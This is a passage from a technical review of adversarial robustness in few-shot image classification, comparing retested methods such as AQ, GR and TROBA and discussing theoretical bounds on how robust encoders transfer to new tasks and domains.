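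This makes gradient masking an unlikely explanation for GR's large lead, but it does not settle the disagreement with Subramanya and Pirsiavash. The retest has the same first author as the original paper and repeats its PGD scores exactly. If the two groups' code scaled the images or the perturbations differently, the difference would affect the AutoAttack scores too. An independent group would need to test both networks with the same code. Oddly, the retest found that R-MAML with a four-layer encoder was more accurate on FC100 under AutoAttack (18.75%) than under PGD (17.67%), although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack.

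The 2024 paper also repeated the exchange of datasets for AQ and GR. The table gives natural accuracy, then accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack, on 5-shot tasks.

| Method | Trained on mini-ImageNet, tested on CIFAR-FS | Trained on CIFAR-FS, tested on mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AQ | 61.05% / 37.33% / 30.97% | 56.90% / 19.10% / 14.20% |
| GR | 60.86% / 45.17% / 42.03% | 50.73% / 33.19% / 30.17% |

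When Dong, Koniusz and colleagues retested GR, its robust accuracy under PGD was more than 7 points lower in both directions than the 52.72% and 40.40% reported in the 2022 paper. The new scores are within 2 points of those for GR without its auxiliary classifier, so the retest may have left that component out. The classification head might also have changed, since they describe fitting a logistic regression to the support features of each new task, whereas the 2022 paper used prototypes. They do not comment on the lower scores, which remove most of the evidence that the auxiliary classifier helps across datasets.

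The new figures also weaken the case for domain overfitting. Under PGD, GR trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-FS kept 86% of the robust accuracy it had when trained on CIFAR-FS, and AQ kept 85%. In the other direction, the shares were 65% and 62%. The methods differ more under AutoAttack, with 83% for GR and 75% for AQ on CIFAR-FS, and 63% and 55% on mini-ImageNet. GR was still much more robust than AQ on the unseen dataset, but mainly because it was more robust to begin with. With one labelled image per class, GR had only 20.12% accuracy under AutoAttack in the harder direction, from CIFAR-FS to mini-ImageNet, which is no better than guessing.

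## When a robust encoder carries over to new tasks and domains

The R-MAML experiments suggest that a few-shot learner's robustness comes almost entirely from its encoder. Swapping mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS showed that an encoder can be much less robust on one dataset than on another. Theoretical work gives some conditions under which robustness carries over. The simplest compares how far an attack can move an image's features with how far those features are from the nearest class boundary.

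### Feature movement and margin

A ProtoNet head assigns a query image to the class with the nearest prototype. Write z for the features of the image, μ_a for the prototype of its correct class and μ_b for the prototype of a rival class. The head prefers a to b when z is closer to μ_a, so the difference between the squared distances decides the matter. The term ‖z‖² cancels in this difference, which leaves

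$$\|z-\mu_b\|^2-\|z-\mu_a\|^2 = 2z\cdot(\mu_a-\mu_b)+\|\mu_b\|^2-\|\mu_a\|^2$$

The right-hand side is linear in z. Moving z by a distance s lowers it by at most 2s‖μ_a − μ_b‖, which happens when z heads straight for the boundary. The distance from z to the boundary, called the margin, is therefore

$$m=\frac{\|z-\mu_b\|^2-\|z-\mu_a\|^2}{2\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|}$$

An attacker changes pixels rather than features, so the encoder's reaction to small changes matters too. If g(x) is the feature vector of the image x, the furthest that an attack can move it is

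$$r=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|$$

When r is smaller than m for every rival class, no permitted attack can change the prediction. In a 5-way task, there are four rival classes to check for each image.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose z = (1, 0), μ_a = (0, 0) and μ_b = (8, 0). The margin is (49 − 1)/16 = 3, so the prediction is safe if an attack can move the features by at most r = 2. Now suppose that on a new domain the classes are closer together, with μ_b = (5, 0), and the encoder is less stable, with r = 2.5. The margin falls to (16 − 1)/10 = 1.5. The head still classifies the clean image correctly, but an attack might move its features to (3.5, 0), past the boundary.

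The smaller margin alone would have removed the guarantee, since the new margin of 1.5 is less than the old r of 2. If only r had changed, the guarantee would have held, because the new r of 2.5 is still less than the old margin of 3. A network can therefore lose robustness on a new domain because it places the new classes close together, even if its encoder is as stable as before.

Having few labelled images also makes the margin less reliable. If an unusual support image had put μ_a at (−2, 0) in the original task, the margin would have fallen from 3 to 2 and would no longer have exceeded r.

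The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the new domain, attacks might only be able to push the features sideways, to (1, 2.5), which is still closer to μ_a than to μ_b. The size of r also means little by itself, because doubling all the features doubles both r and m without changing any prediction.

### Feature movement on other datasets

The same reasoning works for any linear head. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that an attack cannot change the prediction y if

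$$\max_{\delta}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\;\le\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y-f_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|}$$

where f_j is the score of class j and W_j holds its weights. For ProtoNet, whose weights are twice the prototypes, the right-hand side is the smallest of the margins m.

To test the condition, they froze two adversarially trained encoders, one from CIFAR-100 and one from ImageNet. They then used ordinary training to fit a new linear head to each of CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (photographs of places such as forests and streets). The heads learned from far more than five images per class, so these are not few-shot tests. The attack was 20-step PGD, with ε = 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder but only 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

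| Encoder | New dataset | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition | Average feature movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% | 1.05 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% | 15.7 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% | 53.2 |
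| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% | 2.75 |

Every image that met the condition also withstood the attack on its prediction, but most of the robust images on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST did not meet it. Meeting the condition did not prove that an image was robust, because Nern and colleagues estimated the feature movement with PGD, which may miss the largest movement.

On CIFAR-10, the ImageNet encoder had 21 points more natural accuracy than the CIFAR-100 encoder but far less robust accuracy, even though the attack on it was one-eighth as large. Both encoders had been stable on their own training datasets, with an average feature movement of 1.27 for ImageNet and 1.0 for CIFAR-100. Stability on the source images and natural accuracy on the new ones were therefore not enough to predict the loss of robustness. The average feature movement on the new images, which can be measured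 without labels, was a warning sign.

Much of that collapse came from enlarging the images. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and Nern and colleagues enlarged them to 256 for the ImageNet encoder. At 128 pixels the same encoder had 86% natural and 57% robust accuracy, and at 64 pixels it had 64% and 48%. The attacker presumably perturbed the enlarged image, which at 256 pixels has 64 times as many values to change as the original. Image size also changed when Dong and colleagues transferred models between mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS, so it could account for some of the robustness lost there.

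Average feature movement is only a rough guide, though. Between 256 and 128 pixels, it fell by a fifth, from 15.7 to 12.7, while robust accuracy more than tripled. Measuring r alone does not capture changes in the margins, and averaging over images does not show which ones are close to a boundary.

In a more controlled test, Nern and colleagues kept the dataset and classes the same and corrupted the images. With a newly fitted head, the CIFAR-100 encoder had 67.3% natural and 46.8% robust accuracy on uncorrupted images from its own dataset. Strong zoom blur lowered natural accuracy by 3.4 points and robust accuracy by 11.3, and average feature movement rose from 0.835 to 1.195. Strong Gaussian noise lowered natural accuracy by a similar amount, 3.7 points, but robust accuracy by only 5.9.

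Nern and colleagues also proved that an attack can raise the average loss by at most the average feature movement, multiplied by a measure of the size of the head's weights and by a constant that depends on the loss. Penalising large weights reduced the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46 for the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence that small weights make a classifier more robust, because halving all the scores can also reduce the rise in loss without changing any prediction, and so without changing robust accuracy.

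### When the encoder adapts too

All these results are for frozen encoders. Nern and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on the new dataset. The effect depended on the encoder. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised natural accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2% but cut robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%. For the ImageNet encoder on Fashion-MNIST, it raised robust accuracy from 0% to 63.5%, and to 73.9% when they fitted the head before fine-tuning the rest.

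Keeping a robust encoder fixed is therefore sensible when it is stable on the new images, but may be the wrong choice otherwise. Nern and colleagues suggest that a large feature movement may mean fine-tuning is necessary. A few-shot learner can't easily follow this advice, because five images per class may be too few to fine-tune an encoder successfully. The robustness recovered on Fashion-MNIST was also measured at 1/255, far below the usual few-shot limit of 8/255.

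### A bound for new tasks on the same images

The margin condition concerns a single image and does not explain how training on some tasks produces an encoder that is robust on others. *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) proves a bound on the robust error of a new task for a two-stage procedure.

1. Train one shared encoder and a separate head for each source task, minimising the average loss on attacked images from all the tasks.
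2. Freeze the encoder and fit a head to the new task's labelled images, again under attack.

This is a form of robust transfer learning with no inner loop. It uses one head per source task instead of a single head for all source classes. The theorem covers various kinds of heads, but they are usually linear.

Suppose there are t source tasks with n labelled images each, and the new task has s labelled images. An image has d input values and k features. Let C_H and C_F measure how complex the available encoders and heads are. For a loss whose value changes at a limited rate, the excess robust loss on the new task is at most of the order of

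$$\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\,C_F}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{d\,C_H}{nt}}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{k\,C_F}{s}}+\kappa$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. "Excess" means in comparison with the ideal encoder and head. The constants ν and κ describe how well the source tasks prepare the encoder for the new one. The term with C_H is the cost of learning the encoder, and it shrinks as the total number of source images, nt, grows. The term with s is the cost of learning the new head, and more source tasks do not reduce it.

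That last term makes the bound useless as a numerical guarantee for five-shot tasks. For linear heads, Watkins and colleagues take C_F to be proportional to k, so the term grows like k/√s. With R2-D2's 72,576 features (k) and 25 support images (s), k/√s is about 14,500. The loss in the theorem has a fixed maximum, and a bound far above that maximum would hold for any encoder. An earlier analysis by Zhun Deng and colleagues, restricted to linear encoders, has √(k/s) instead, which would still be about 54. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting accuracy.

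Watkins and colleagues also derive a better rate for smooth, nonnegative losses. If some encoder and heads make no errors under attack, the square roots disappear and the excess loss shrinks faster as the number of images grows. The few-shot results are far from error-free under attack.

### What the bound assumes

The strongest assumption is that all tasks, including the new one, draw their images from the same distribution, so that only the labels may differ. For example, with a single collection of photographs, one source task might be to decide whether a photograph shows an animal, another whether it was taken outdoors, and the new task whether it shows a vehicle. The bound does not apply to domain shift, such as moving a network from mini-ImageNet to CIFAR-FS, because the images then come from a different distribution.

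Taken literally, the bound does not apply to the standard few-shot benchmark either. A task with lions and guitars contains no images from a task with hourglasses and trifles, so the two tasks have different image distributions even within mini-ImageNet. The bound covers task shift only when the new task classifies the same kinds of images in a new way. It does not cover attack shift, because the permitted perturbations are the same in training and testing.

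Watkins and colleagues further assume that one ideal encoder h* suits every task, that an image's label depends on the image only through the features of h*, and that the best predictor for each task consists of h* and a suitable head. The source tasks must also be diverse in a particular sense. Write R_src(h) for the average robust loss on the source tasks when encoder h has the best possible heads, and R_new(h) for the same on the new task. Every alternative encoder h must satisfy

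$$R_{\mathrm{new}}(h)-R_{\mathrm{new}}(h^*)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\nu}\big(R_{\mathrm{src}}(h)-R_{\mathrm{src}}(h^*)\big)+\kappa$$

An encoder that does almost as well as h* on the source tasks must then do almost as well as h* on the new one. Suppose all the source tasks depend on colour and the new task depends on shape. An encoder that ignores shape would do perfectly well in training but fail on the new task, so only a κ large enough to make the bound worthless could satisfy the inequality.

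This definition compares only losses, so it can also be stated for a new task with different images. But that would assume most of what needs explaining, which is that an encoder robust on the source images is also robust on the new ones. The definition is also hard to check on real data, because a researcher would need to know h* and compare it with every other encoder.

The theorem also assumes that the loss is bounded and that the outputs of the encoder and heads can change only at a limited rate as their inputs change. For the encoder, this limits the feature movement r. The attacks must stay within a bounded range and produce valid inputs, such as images with permitted pixel values. Finally, the theorem assumes that training finds the best weights and the attack finds the worst perturbation, whereas actual training uses gradient descent and PGD.

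Watkins and colleagues fit the new head with adversarial training, whereas AQ fits it to clean support images, so their bound does not cover clean adaptation like AQ's. In the mini-ImageNet experiments with AQ and R-MAML, however, adversarial adaptation made little difference.

### A transformer that adapts from clean examples

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) analyses clean adaptation for a different kind of learner, the transformer, which is the type of network used in large language models. The transformer takes the labelled examples and the query together as input and predicts the query's label without changing any weights, which is called in-context learning. During pretraining, the labelled examples are clean and an attacker perturbs the query, as in AQ. Kumano simplifies the transformer by making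 its attention layers linear.

Each task has two classes, whose examples form Gaussian clouds on opposite sides of the origin. An example with label y = ±1 is x = yUa, where U is a rotation or reflection and a is a random vector with mean μ and covariance Σ. All tasks share μ and Σ and differ only in U. The attacker may move the query by a limited Euclidean distance, which limits the total change rather than the change to each input value.

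For this family, the best robust classifier is linear, with weights

$$w=U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's limit. If the features before rotation are uncorrelated, the weight of feature i is μ_i/(λ_i + τ), where λ_i is its variance. As an invented example, let one feature have mean 1 and variance 1, and let another have mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attack, their weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier relies mostly on the faint but consistent feature. At τ = 1, which corresponds to an attack limit of about 0.51, the weights are 0.5 and about 0.1. The robust classifier relies mostly on the strong feature, because a small perturbation can easily overwhelm the faint one.

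Kumano proves that a transformer adversarially pretrained on T tasks comes close to this classifier on any new task in the family. With N labelled examples in the new task, its robust error exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

The bound therefore reaches zero only if both the number of pretraining tasks and the number of examples grow. The attack must be too small to cancel the difference between the class means, and training must find the best weights within a size limit. The transformer also needs enough layers. If the features are uncorrelated and all have nonzero means, one layer for each distinct variance is enough.

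A transformer pretrained without attacks does not reach the lowest robust error even with unlimited tasks and examples, except when one layer is enough. It learns weights suited to clean queries, and clean examples at test time do not correct them. This agrees with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that an ordinary network has almost no robustness after clean adaptation, although their encoders and images are very different.

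The new tasks are closely related to the old ones. Because μ and Σ never change, pretraining can in effect teach the transformer which features are fragile. The transformer then needs the labelled examples only to infer how the new task is rotated. Unlike Watkins and colleagues, Kumano allows the inputs to change between tasks, but only by rotation or reflection. The theorem would not apply to a new domain with different fragile features. Kumano lists task-dependent means and covariances, and non-Gaussian data, as open problems.

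The theory is also discouraging for few-shot learning. Ordinary prediction needs one labelled example to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs a number that grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input values, to come equally close. Quadrupling the number of input values therefore doubles the number of examples required. This result applies to the Gaussian model, but Goldblum and colleagues likewise found AQ far closer to chance with one labelled image per class than with five.

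Kumano's experiments on real images used six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention and two-class tasks, with separate classes for pretraining and testing. On Tiny ImageNet, standard pretraining gave 77.4% natural and 27.6% robust accuracy, while adversarial pretraining gave 67.0% and 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard pretraining gave 78.0% and 23.8%, and adversarial pretraining gave 74.6% and 62.4%. Chance accuracy is 50% with two classes, so the 52.8% robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is barely better than guessing. Caltech-256 provides better evidence that robustness carried over to new classes.

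In an earlier paper, Kumano and colleagues studied a single-layer transformer and data whose features came in only two sizes. They bounded the average margin under attack, whereas the 2026 theorem bounds the error rate directly. The average margin does not determine robust accuracy. If one image has a margin of +10 and nine have margins of −1, the average is positive even though the model misclassifies 90% of the images.

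### The trend across 706 ordinary classifiers

Neither theorem covers a realistic change of images, but there are many measurements for ordinary robust classifiers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 of them in *OODRobustBench*, using about 60,700 adversarial evaluations. They used 23 dataset shifts, which change the images but keep the classes. Eight are alternative datasets, four each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 15 are corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. They also tested six attack shifts, including a larger ε, a different way of measuring the perturbation, and attacks that recolour or warp the image.

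The table gives the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Classifiers | Dataset shift | Attack shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel value | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on Euclidean distance | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, limit on each pixel value | 27 | 22 |

The drop varies widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers with a limit on each pixel value, it was 30 points under fog, 32 under reduced contrast, and 38 on CIFAR10-R, one of the alternative datasets.

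Despite these losses, a classifier's robustness on its own dataset was a good predictor of its robustness on shifted images. The relation was nearly linear for many of the shifts, and Li and colleagues used it to estimate that existing methods could reach at most 43% robust accuracy under dataset shift on ImageNet.

Li and colleagues also found that the most robust classifiers lost the most points of robust accuracy under dataset shift, and concluded that progress on the source dataset brings diminishing returns. Much of that progress still survived in their results for two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The most robust one fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, and one of the weakest fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. The stronger classifier's lead shrank from 27 points to 19, but it kept a larger share of its robust accuracy (63%, compared with 58%).

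The strongest classifier's natural accuracy also dropped, from 93.2% to 76.0%, which accounts for roughly half of the 26-point loss in robust accuracy. If the ratio of robust to natural accuracy had stayed the same, robust accuracy would have been about 57.7%.

Some methods did not follow the trend. HAT lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and fell from 22nd place on the source dataset to 57th under shift. HE rose from 70th to 3rd because it withstood unfamiliar attacks unusually well. Robustness to attacks within the usual pixel limits also poorly predicted robustness to other kinds of attack, such as recolouring.

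### Why few-shot learners may not follow the trend

Li and colleagues deliberately excluded unseen classes. Their classifiers learned the boundaries between ten CIFAR-10 classes from thousands of images per class and kept those boundaries under shift. A few-shot learner has to form boundaries between new classes from a handful of images. Its margins depend on how well the encoder separates those classes and on which support images it gets, and source robustness measures neither. Tests by Nern and colleagues also show that two encoders with similar stability on their own datasets can differ greatly on new data.

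Few-shot robust accuracies also cover a narrower range, and much of it is so close to chance that sampling error and small differences in the attack can change how the methods rank. A trend that is clear across hundreds of classifiers with widely different robustness might be impossible to see in few-shot results.

In the cross-dataset scores from Dong and colleagues, AQ and R-MAML clearly depart from the trend. Whichever dataset the two methods were trained on, the one that was more robust on that dataset was less robust on the other. The scores cover only three methods, which is too few to estimate a correlation.

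## Changing the labels that the training attack targets

In adversarial training, labels define both the loss that the network lowers and the loss that the attack raises. They determine which errors the attack targets, and so which perturbations the encoder learns to resist. If robustness fails to carry over to unseen domains because the training attack targeted the wrong errors, changing the labels might help. One group removed class labels from the attack. Another trained two encoders on the same images, with a different kind of label for each, and merged their weights.

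### The directions an attack explores

Suppose a linear head with weights w_j for class j classifies an encoder's features z, and p_j is the probability it gives to class j. For an image of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_z L = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,(w_j - w_y)$$

The attacker pushes the features towards the rival classes, and hardest towards those to which the head already assigns high probability. Moving the features at right angles to all the differences w_j − w_y has no effect on the loss. With N classes, these differences span at most N − 1 dimensions, which is four in a 5-way task and 63 in a classifier of all 64 mini-ImageNet training classes, even if the encoder has hundreds of features.

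Suppose the training classes are dogs, cars and violins. The attacker looks for changes that make a dog resemble a car or a violin, and the encoder learns to suppress them. If a new task is to distinguish two dog breeds, the attacker instead looks for changes that make one breed resemble the other. The training attack did not target these changes.

AQ fits a new head for every task, and 64 classes allow more than 7.6 million sets of five. But every task separates some of the same 64 classes, so extra tasks mostly repeat old distinctions in new combinations. This is a reason the choice of labels could matter, but it does not mean the encoder must be fragile elsewhere, because early layers that damp all small perturbations would help with any distinction.

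### An attack without class labels

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained a robust encoder without any class labels. Their method, RoCL (robust contrastive learning), treats every image as a class of its own. It makes two versions of an image x, t(x) and t′(x), by random cropping, flipping and recolouring. The attacker then perturbs one version so that the encoder confuses it with a different picture:

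$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{\,s(t(x)+\delta,\;t'(x))/\tau}}{e^{\,s(t(x)+\delta,\;t'(x))/\tau}+\sum_{x'}e^{\,s(t(x)+\delta,\;x')/\tau}}$$

Here s is the cosine similarity between two images' features, x′ runs over the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant. The loss has the same form as R-MAML's contrastive task. The attacker can raise the loss by making the attacked version's features less like those of t′(x) or more like those of another image in the batch. Training then pulls the features of the attacked version and the two clean versions together.

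The trained encoder can't predict classes, so Kim and colleagues used class labels to train a linear head on its features. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack in the last column limits the sum of all the pixel changes, and none of the networks were trained on attacks with this kind of limit.

| Training | Natural accuracy | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Limit on the sum of changes |
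|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with class labels | 81.63% | 44.50% | 14.47% | 55.74% |
| TRADES | 77.03% | 48.01% | 22.55% | 53.79% |
| TRADES with RoCL's augmentations | 73.26% | 42.71% | 17.71% | 55.95% |
| RoCL, head fitted to clean images | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% | 76.17% |
| RoCL, head fitted to attacked images | 80.43% | 47.69% | 15.53% | 75.05% |

The encoder trained without labels was nearly as robust at the training limit as one trained with them. But with a head fitted to clean images, its accuracy at 16/255 was slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Its large advantage over ordinary adversarial training was against the unfamiliar attack, where it led by 20 points.

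RoCL was much less robust when transferred to another dataset. Its encoder trained on CIFAR-100 had 73.93% natural and 18.62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.05% and 17.70% for an earlier transfer method that used class labels and a larger network. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, RoCL reached 45.84% and 15.33%, and the earlier method 41.59% and 11.63%. When transferred to CIFAR-10, both methods kept about a quarter of their natural accuracy under attack, whereas RoCL trained on CIFAR-10 itself kept almost half. Removing the class labels evidently did not make the encoder robust on every dataset. The classification heads in these tests were also trained on far more than five images per class.

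When Kim and colleagues used a simpler attack that only lowers the cosine similarity between the two versions of an image and ignores other images, robust accuracy fell from 40.27% to 9.30%. An attack that raises the squared distance between the two versions gave 40.12% robust accuracy, and natural accuracy was 4.6 points higher than with the original attack. The method therefore doesn't need an attack that confuses an image with other images.

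Kim and colleagues also used the instance-level attack on RoCL to craft perturbations for other networks. These perturbations cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained network to 47.25%, while those crafted on the TRADES network left it at 77.48%. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack is strong. But accuracy barely changed, at 47.42%, when they doubled ε, the limit on perturbation size, to 16/255. A larger ε should lower accuracy further, so something other than the perturbations probably caused much of the loss, perhaps the cropping and recolouring of the images before the attack.

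### From single images back to classes

An encoder can resist attacks on a picture's identity and still be weak against attacks on its class. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that robustness is easily lost in moving from label-free training to a task with class labels, even if both use images from the same distribution. In the RoCL results, the head fitted to clean images was 7.4 points less robust than the one fitted to attacked images. Most few-shot learners fit their heads to clean support images, so this loss would affect them.

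One of their remedies reintroduces a coarser kind of label by sorting the training images into clusters, using features from a separately pretrained encoder. They then run adversarial training with the clusters as classes, alongside the contrastive loss. They also attack the whole image instead of an augmented crop, because an attacker at test time perturbs whole images. The full method, which also adds a version of each image containing only its fine detail, improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.44 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.45 on CIFAR-100 over earlier label-free methods. In their experiments the encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, so the clusters bring in information from outside the training set.

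*Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers another reason why instance labels could help. It treats the identity of each picture as a finer version of an unknown class label, just as recognising types of car is a finer version of recognising cars. If no permitted perturbation can make a picture resemble any other picture more than itself, none can make it resemble a picture of another class that closely. But this demands more than classification needs, since confusing two pictures of the same dog breed does no harm when the task is to recognise the breed. The network may therefore use capacity on distinctions that no task needs. The guarantee would also cover only images on which the encoder resists the attack, and it may not do so on images from a new domain.

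Xu and colleagues regard augmentation as changing an image's style but not its content, so they also penalise the encoder when the relation between an image and its attacked version depends on the augmentation. On STL-10, this raised robust accuracy from 46.49% to 47.66% and natural accuracy from 69.59% to 72.30%. Such training should help when a new domain differs from the old one mainly in ways that cropping and recolouring imitate, but help less when the objects themselves are unfamiliar.

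### Separating labels from augmentation

RoCL changes both the labels and the augmentation, so Kim and colleagues also trained TRADES with RoCL's augmentations as a control. TRADES's robust accuracy fell from 48.01% to 42.71%, so stronger augmentation alone does not explain RoCL's result. But this control can't fully separate the two influences, because in contrastive learning the augmentation defines which images share a label. Without it, the two clean versions of an image would be identical, and there would be little to learn from matching them.

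Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, found that both strong and weak augmentation harm label-free adversarial training, and that medium augmentation does not close the gap to training with labels. Their method starts with strong augmentation and gradually weakens it. They report that this improved robustness under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by 8.84% over the best earlier label-free method. This is a larger gain than many changes to the attack itself have produced. They also say that theirs was the first label-free method to beat ordinary adversarial training with class labels.

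Adversarial training can also improve robustness to unfamiliar attacks while keeping the labels. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) adds a term that rewards consistent predictions to adversarial training with class labels. On CIFAR-10, the term raised the robust accuracy of a wide network from 45.62% to 52.36%. Under an attack with a limit on the sum of changes, it raised the accuracy of TRADES from 29.58% to 48.32%, a gain about as large as RoCL's advantage over ordinary adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, however, it added less than one percentage point of accuracy against each of six unfamiliar attacks.

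### Meta-learning with two views

*Few-shot Transferable Robust Representation Learning via Bilevel Attacks* (Kim, Ha and Hwang, 2022) applies the instance-level attack to meta-learning, with the stated goal of robustness on unseen domains.

1. Augment the same images in two different ways, which gives two sets of views.
2. Starting from the shared encoder weights, take inner gradient steps on the two sets.
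3. Attack each view so as to raise the instance classification loss, which needs no class labels.
4. In the outer loop, update the shared weights so that the features of the two attacked views agree.

ADML also adapted the shared weights twice, once to clean support images and once to attacked ones, and then scored the results with class labels. Here the two adaptations use different augmentations, and the outer loop rewards agreement between views.

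The October 2023 revision, *Learning Transferable Adversarial Robust Representations via Multi-view Consistency*, describes the method as having dual encoders. Updating one copy of the encoder on each view makes the two copies differ. A label-free attack then maximises the discrepancy between the views, and training reduces it. Using two encoders probably helps because the attack starts from a larger disagreement than augmentation alone would produce.

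The two descriptions of the attack overlap. Raising the instance loss usually pushes an image's two versions apart, but it can also move one of them towards a different image. An attack on the discrepancy alone does not involve other images. RoCL's experiments suggest that the choice of discrepancy measure could matter a lot, since squared distance worked well there and cosine similarity did not. The abstracts do not make clear whether the revision changed the attack or only its description.

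The 2022 abstract claims a significant advantage over earlier robust meta-learners but gives no figure. The revised abstract claims to improve on their robust accuracy by "over 10%" on few-shot tasks from unseen domains, which could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the earlier accuracy. If the earlier accuracy was 20%, a gain of ten points would raise it to 30%, but a gain of a tenth would raise it only to 22%, barely better than guessing in a 5-way task. The revised abstract names no datasets, scores or ε, so the claim can't be checked from the abstract alone.

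### The two-view method on unseen datasets

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues independently retested the 2022 version, which they call TROBA. They trained it with a ResNet-12 encoder on one dataset and tested it on another. The table shows natural accuracy, then accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack, on 5-way 5-shot tasks at ε = 8/255.

| Method | mini-ImageNet to CIFAR-FS | mini-ImageNet to FC100 | CIFAR-FS to mini-ImageNet |
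|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 61.05% / 37.33% / 30.97% | 47.66% / 25.31% / 19.45% | 56.90% / 19.10% / 14.20% |
| GR | 60.86% / 45.17% / 42.03% | 45.91% / 33.92% / 30.79% | 50.73% / 33.19% / 30.17% |
| TROBA | 62.44% / 46.24% / 43.75% | 45.51% / 34.05% / 31.56% | 52.46% / 29.27% / 26.92% |

Under AutoAttack, TROBA led AQ by 12 to 13 points in all three tests. Under PGD, it led by 8.9, 8.7 and 10.2 points, each at least 24% of AQ's accuracy. A claim of more than ten points over earlier meta-learners is therefore plausible, although the size of the lead depends on the attack. With one labelled image per class, the lead under AutoAttack was between 7.5 and 9.6 points.

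TROBA compares less favourably with GR, which does no meta-learning and trains with class labels. GR was about as robust as TROBA after training on mini-ImageNet and 3 to 4 points more robust after training on CIFAR-FS. It was also more robust in all three 1-shot tests. GR's PGD scores from 2022 were higher and would widen the gap. TROBA's advantage over meta-learners does not extend to GR, a good transfer method that the "over 10%" claim did not cover.

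This result counts against a strong version of the argument about attack directions. If the distinctions in the training attack were the main limit on robustness, an attack on individual images should have beaten one on 64 classes. The retest is not conclusive, because Dong, Koniusz and colleagues ran it as a comparison for their own method and do not describe how they tuned TROBA.

The comparison also can't show why TROBA beat AQ, because the two methods differ in their labels, augmentation, inner loop and outer loss. A more informative experiment would keep both views and both adaptations but attack the class loss, so that only the attack's labels changed. Neither abstract mentions such an experiment.

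### Two learners with different labels

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues' own method, RESISTANCE, keeps class labels but uses them in two ways. It trains two encoders of the same architecture on the same query images.

The similarity learner works on tasks, as AQ does, and uses class prototypes as its head. The class learner ignores the division into tasks and classifies each query among all the training classes. Both learners use a TRADES-style loss, but a separate attack targets each one, so the same image receives two different perturbations.

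Dong, Koniusz and colleagues argue that the similarity learner fails under weaker attacks than the class learner. A similarity learner only has to match queries to a few support images, so it can leave a class scattered over several clusters, some of them touching other classes. Small perturbations are then enough to move an image across a class boundary. A class learner has to separate every training class at once, which gives more compact clusters, and only a stronger attack can move an image out of its class. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional plot of the features from a single task, which is weak evidence because reducing the features to two dimensions can create or hide overlaps.

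Accuracy gives better support. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-FS, the similarity learner was more accurate than the class learner on clean images but less accurate under attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. More of the images it classified correctly were therefore close enough to the decision boundary for the attack to push them across.

### Averaging the weights

To combine the learners, RESISTANCE keeps a third set of weights, θ_u, which follows the similarity learner's weights θ_s and the class learner's weights θ_c:

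$$\theta_u \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_u + (1-\beta)\big[\gamma\,\theta_s + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_c\big]$$

With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, each update moves θ_u 1% of the way towards the midpoint of the two learners' parameters. Merging starts at epoch 40 of 50, and every ten iterations the algorithm copies θ_u back into both learners. For a new task, the method keeps only θ_u and fits a logistic regression head to the clean support images.

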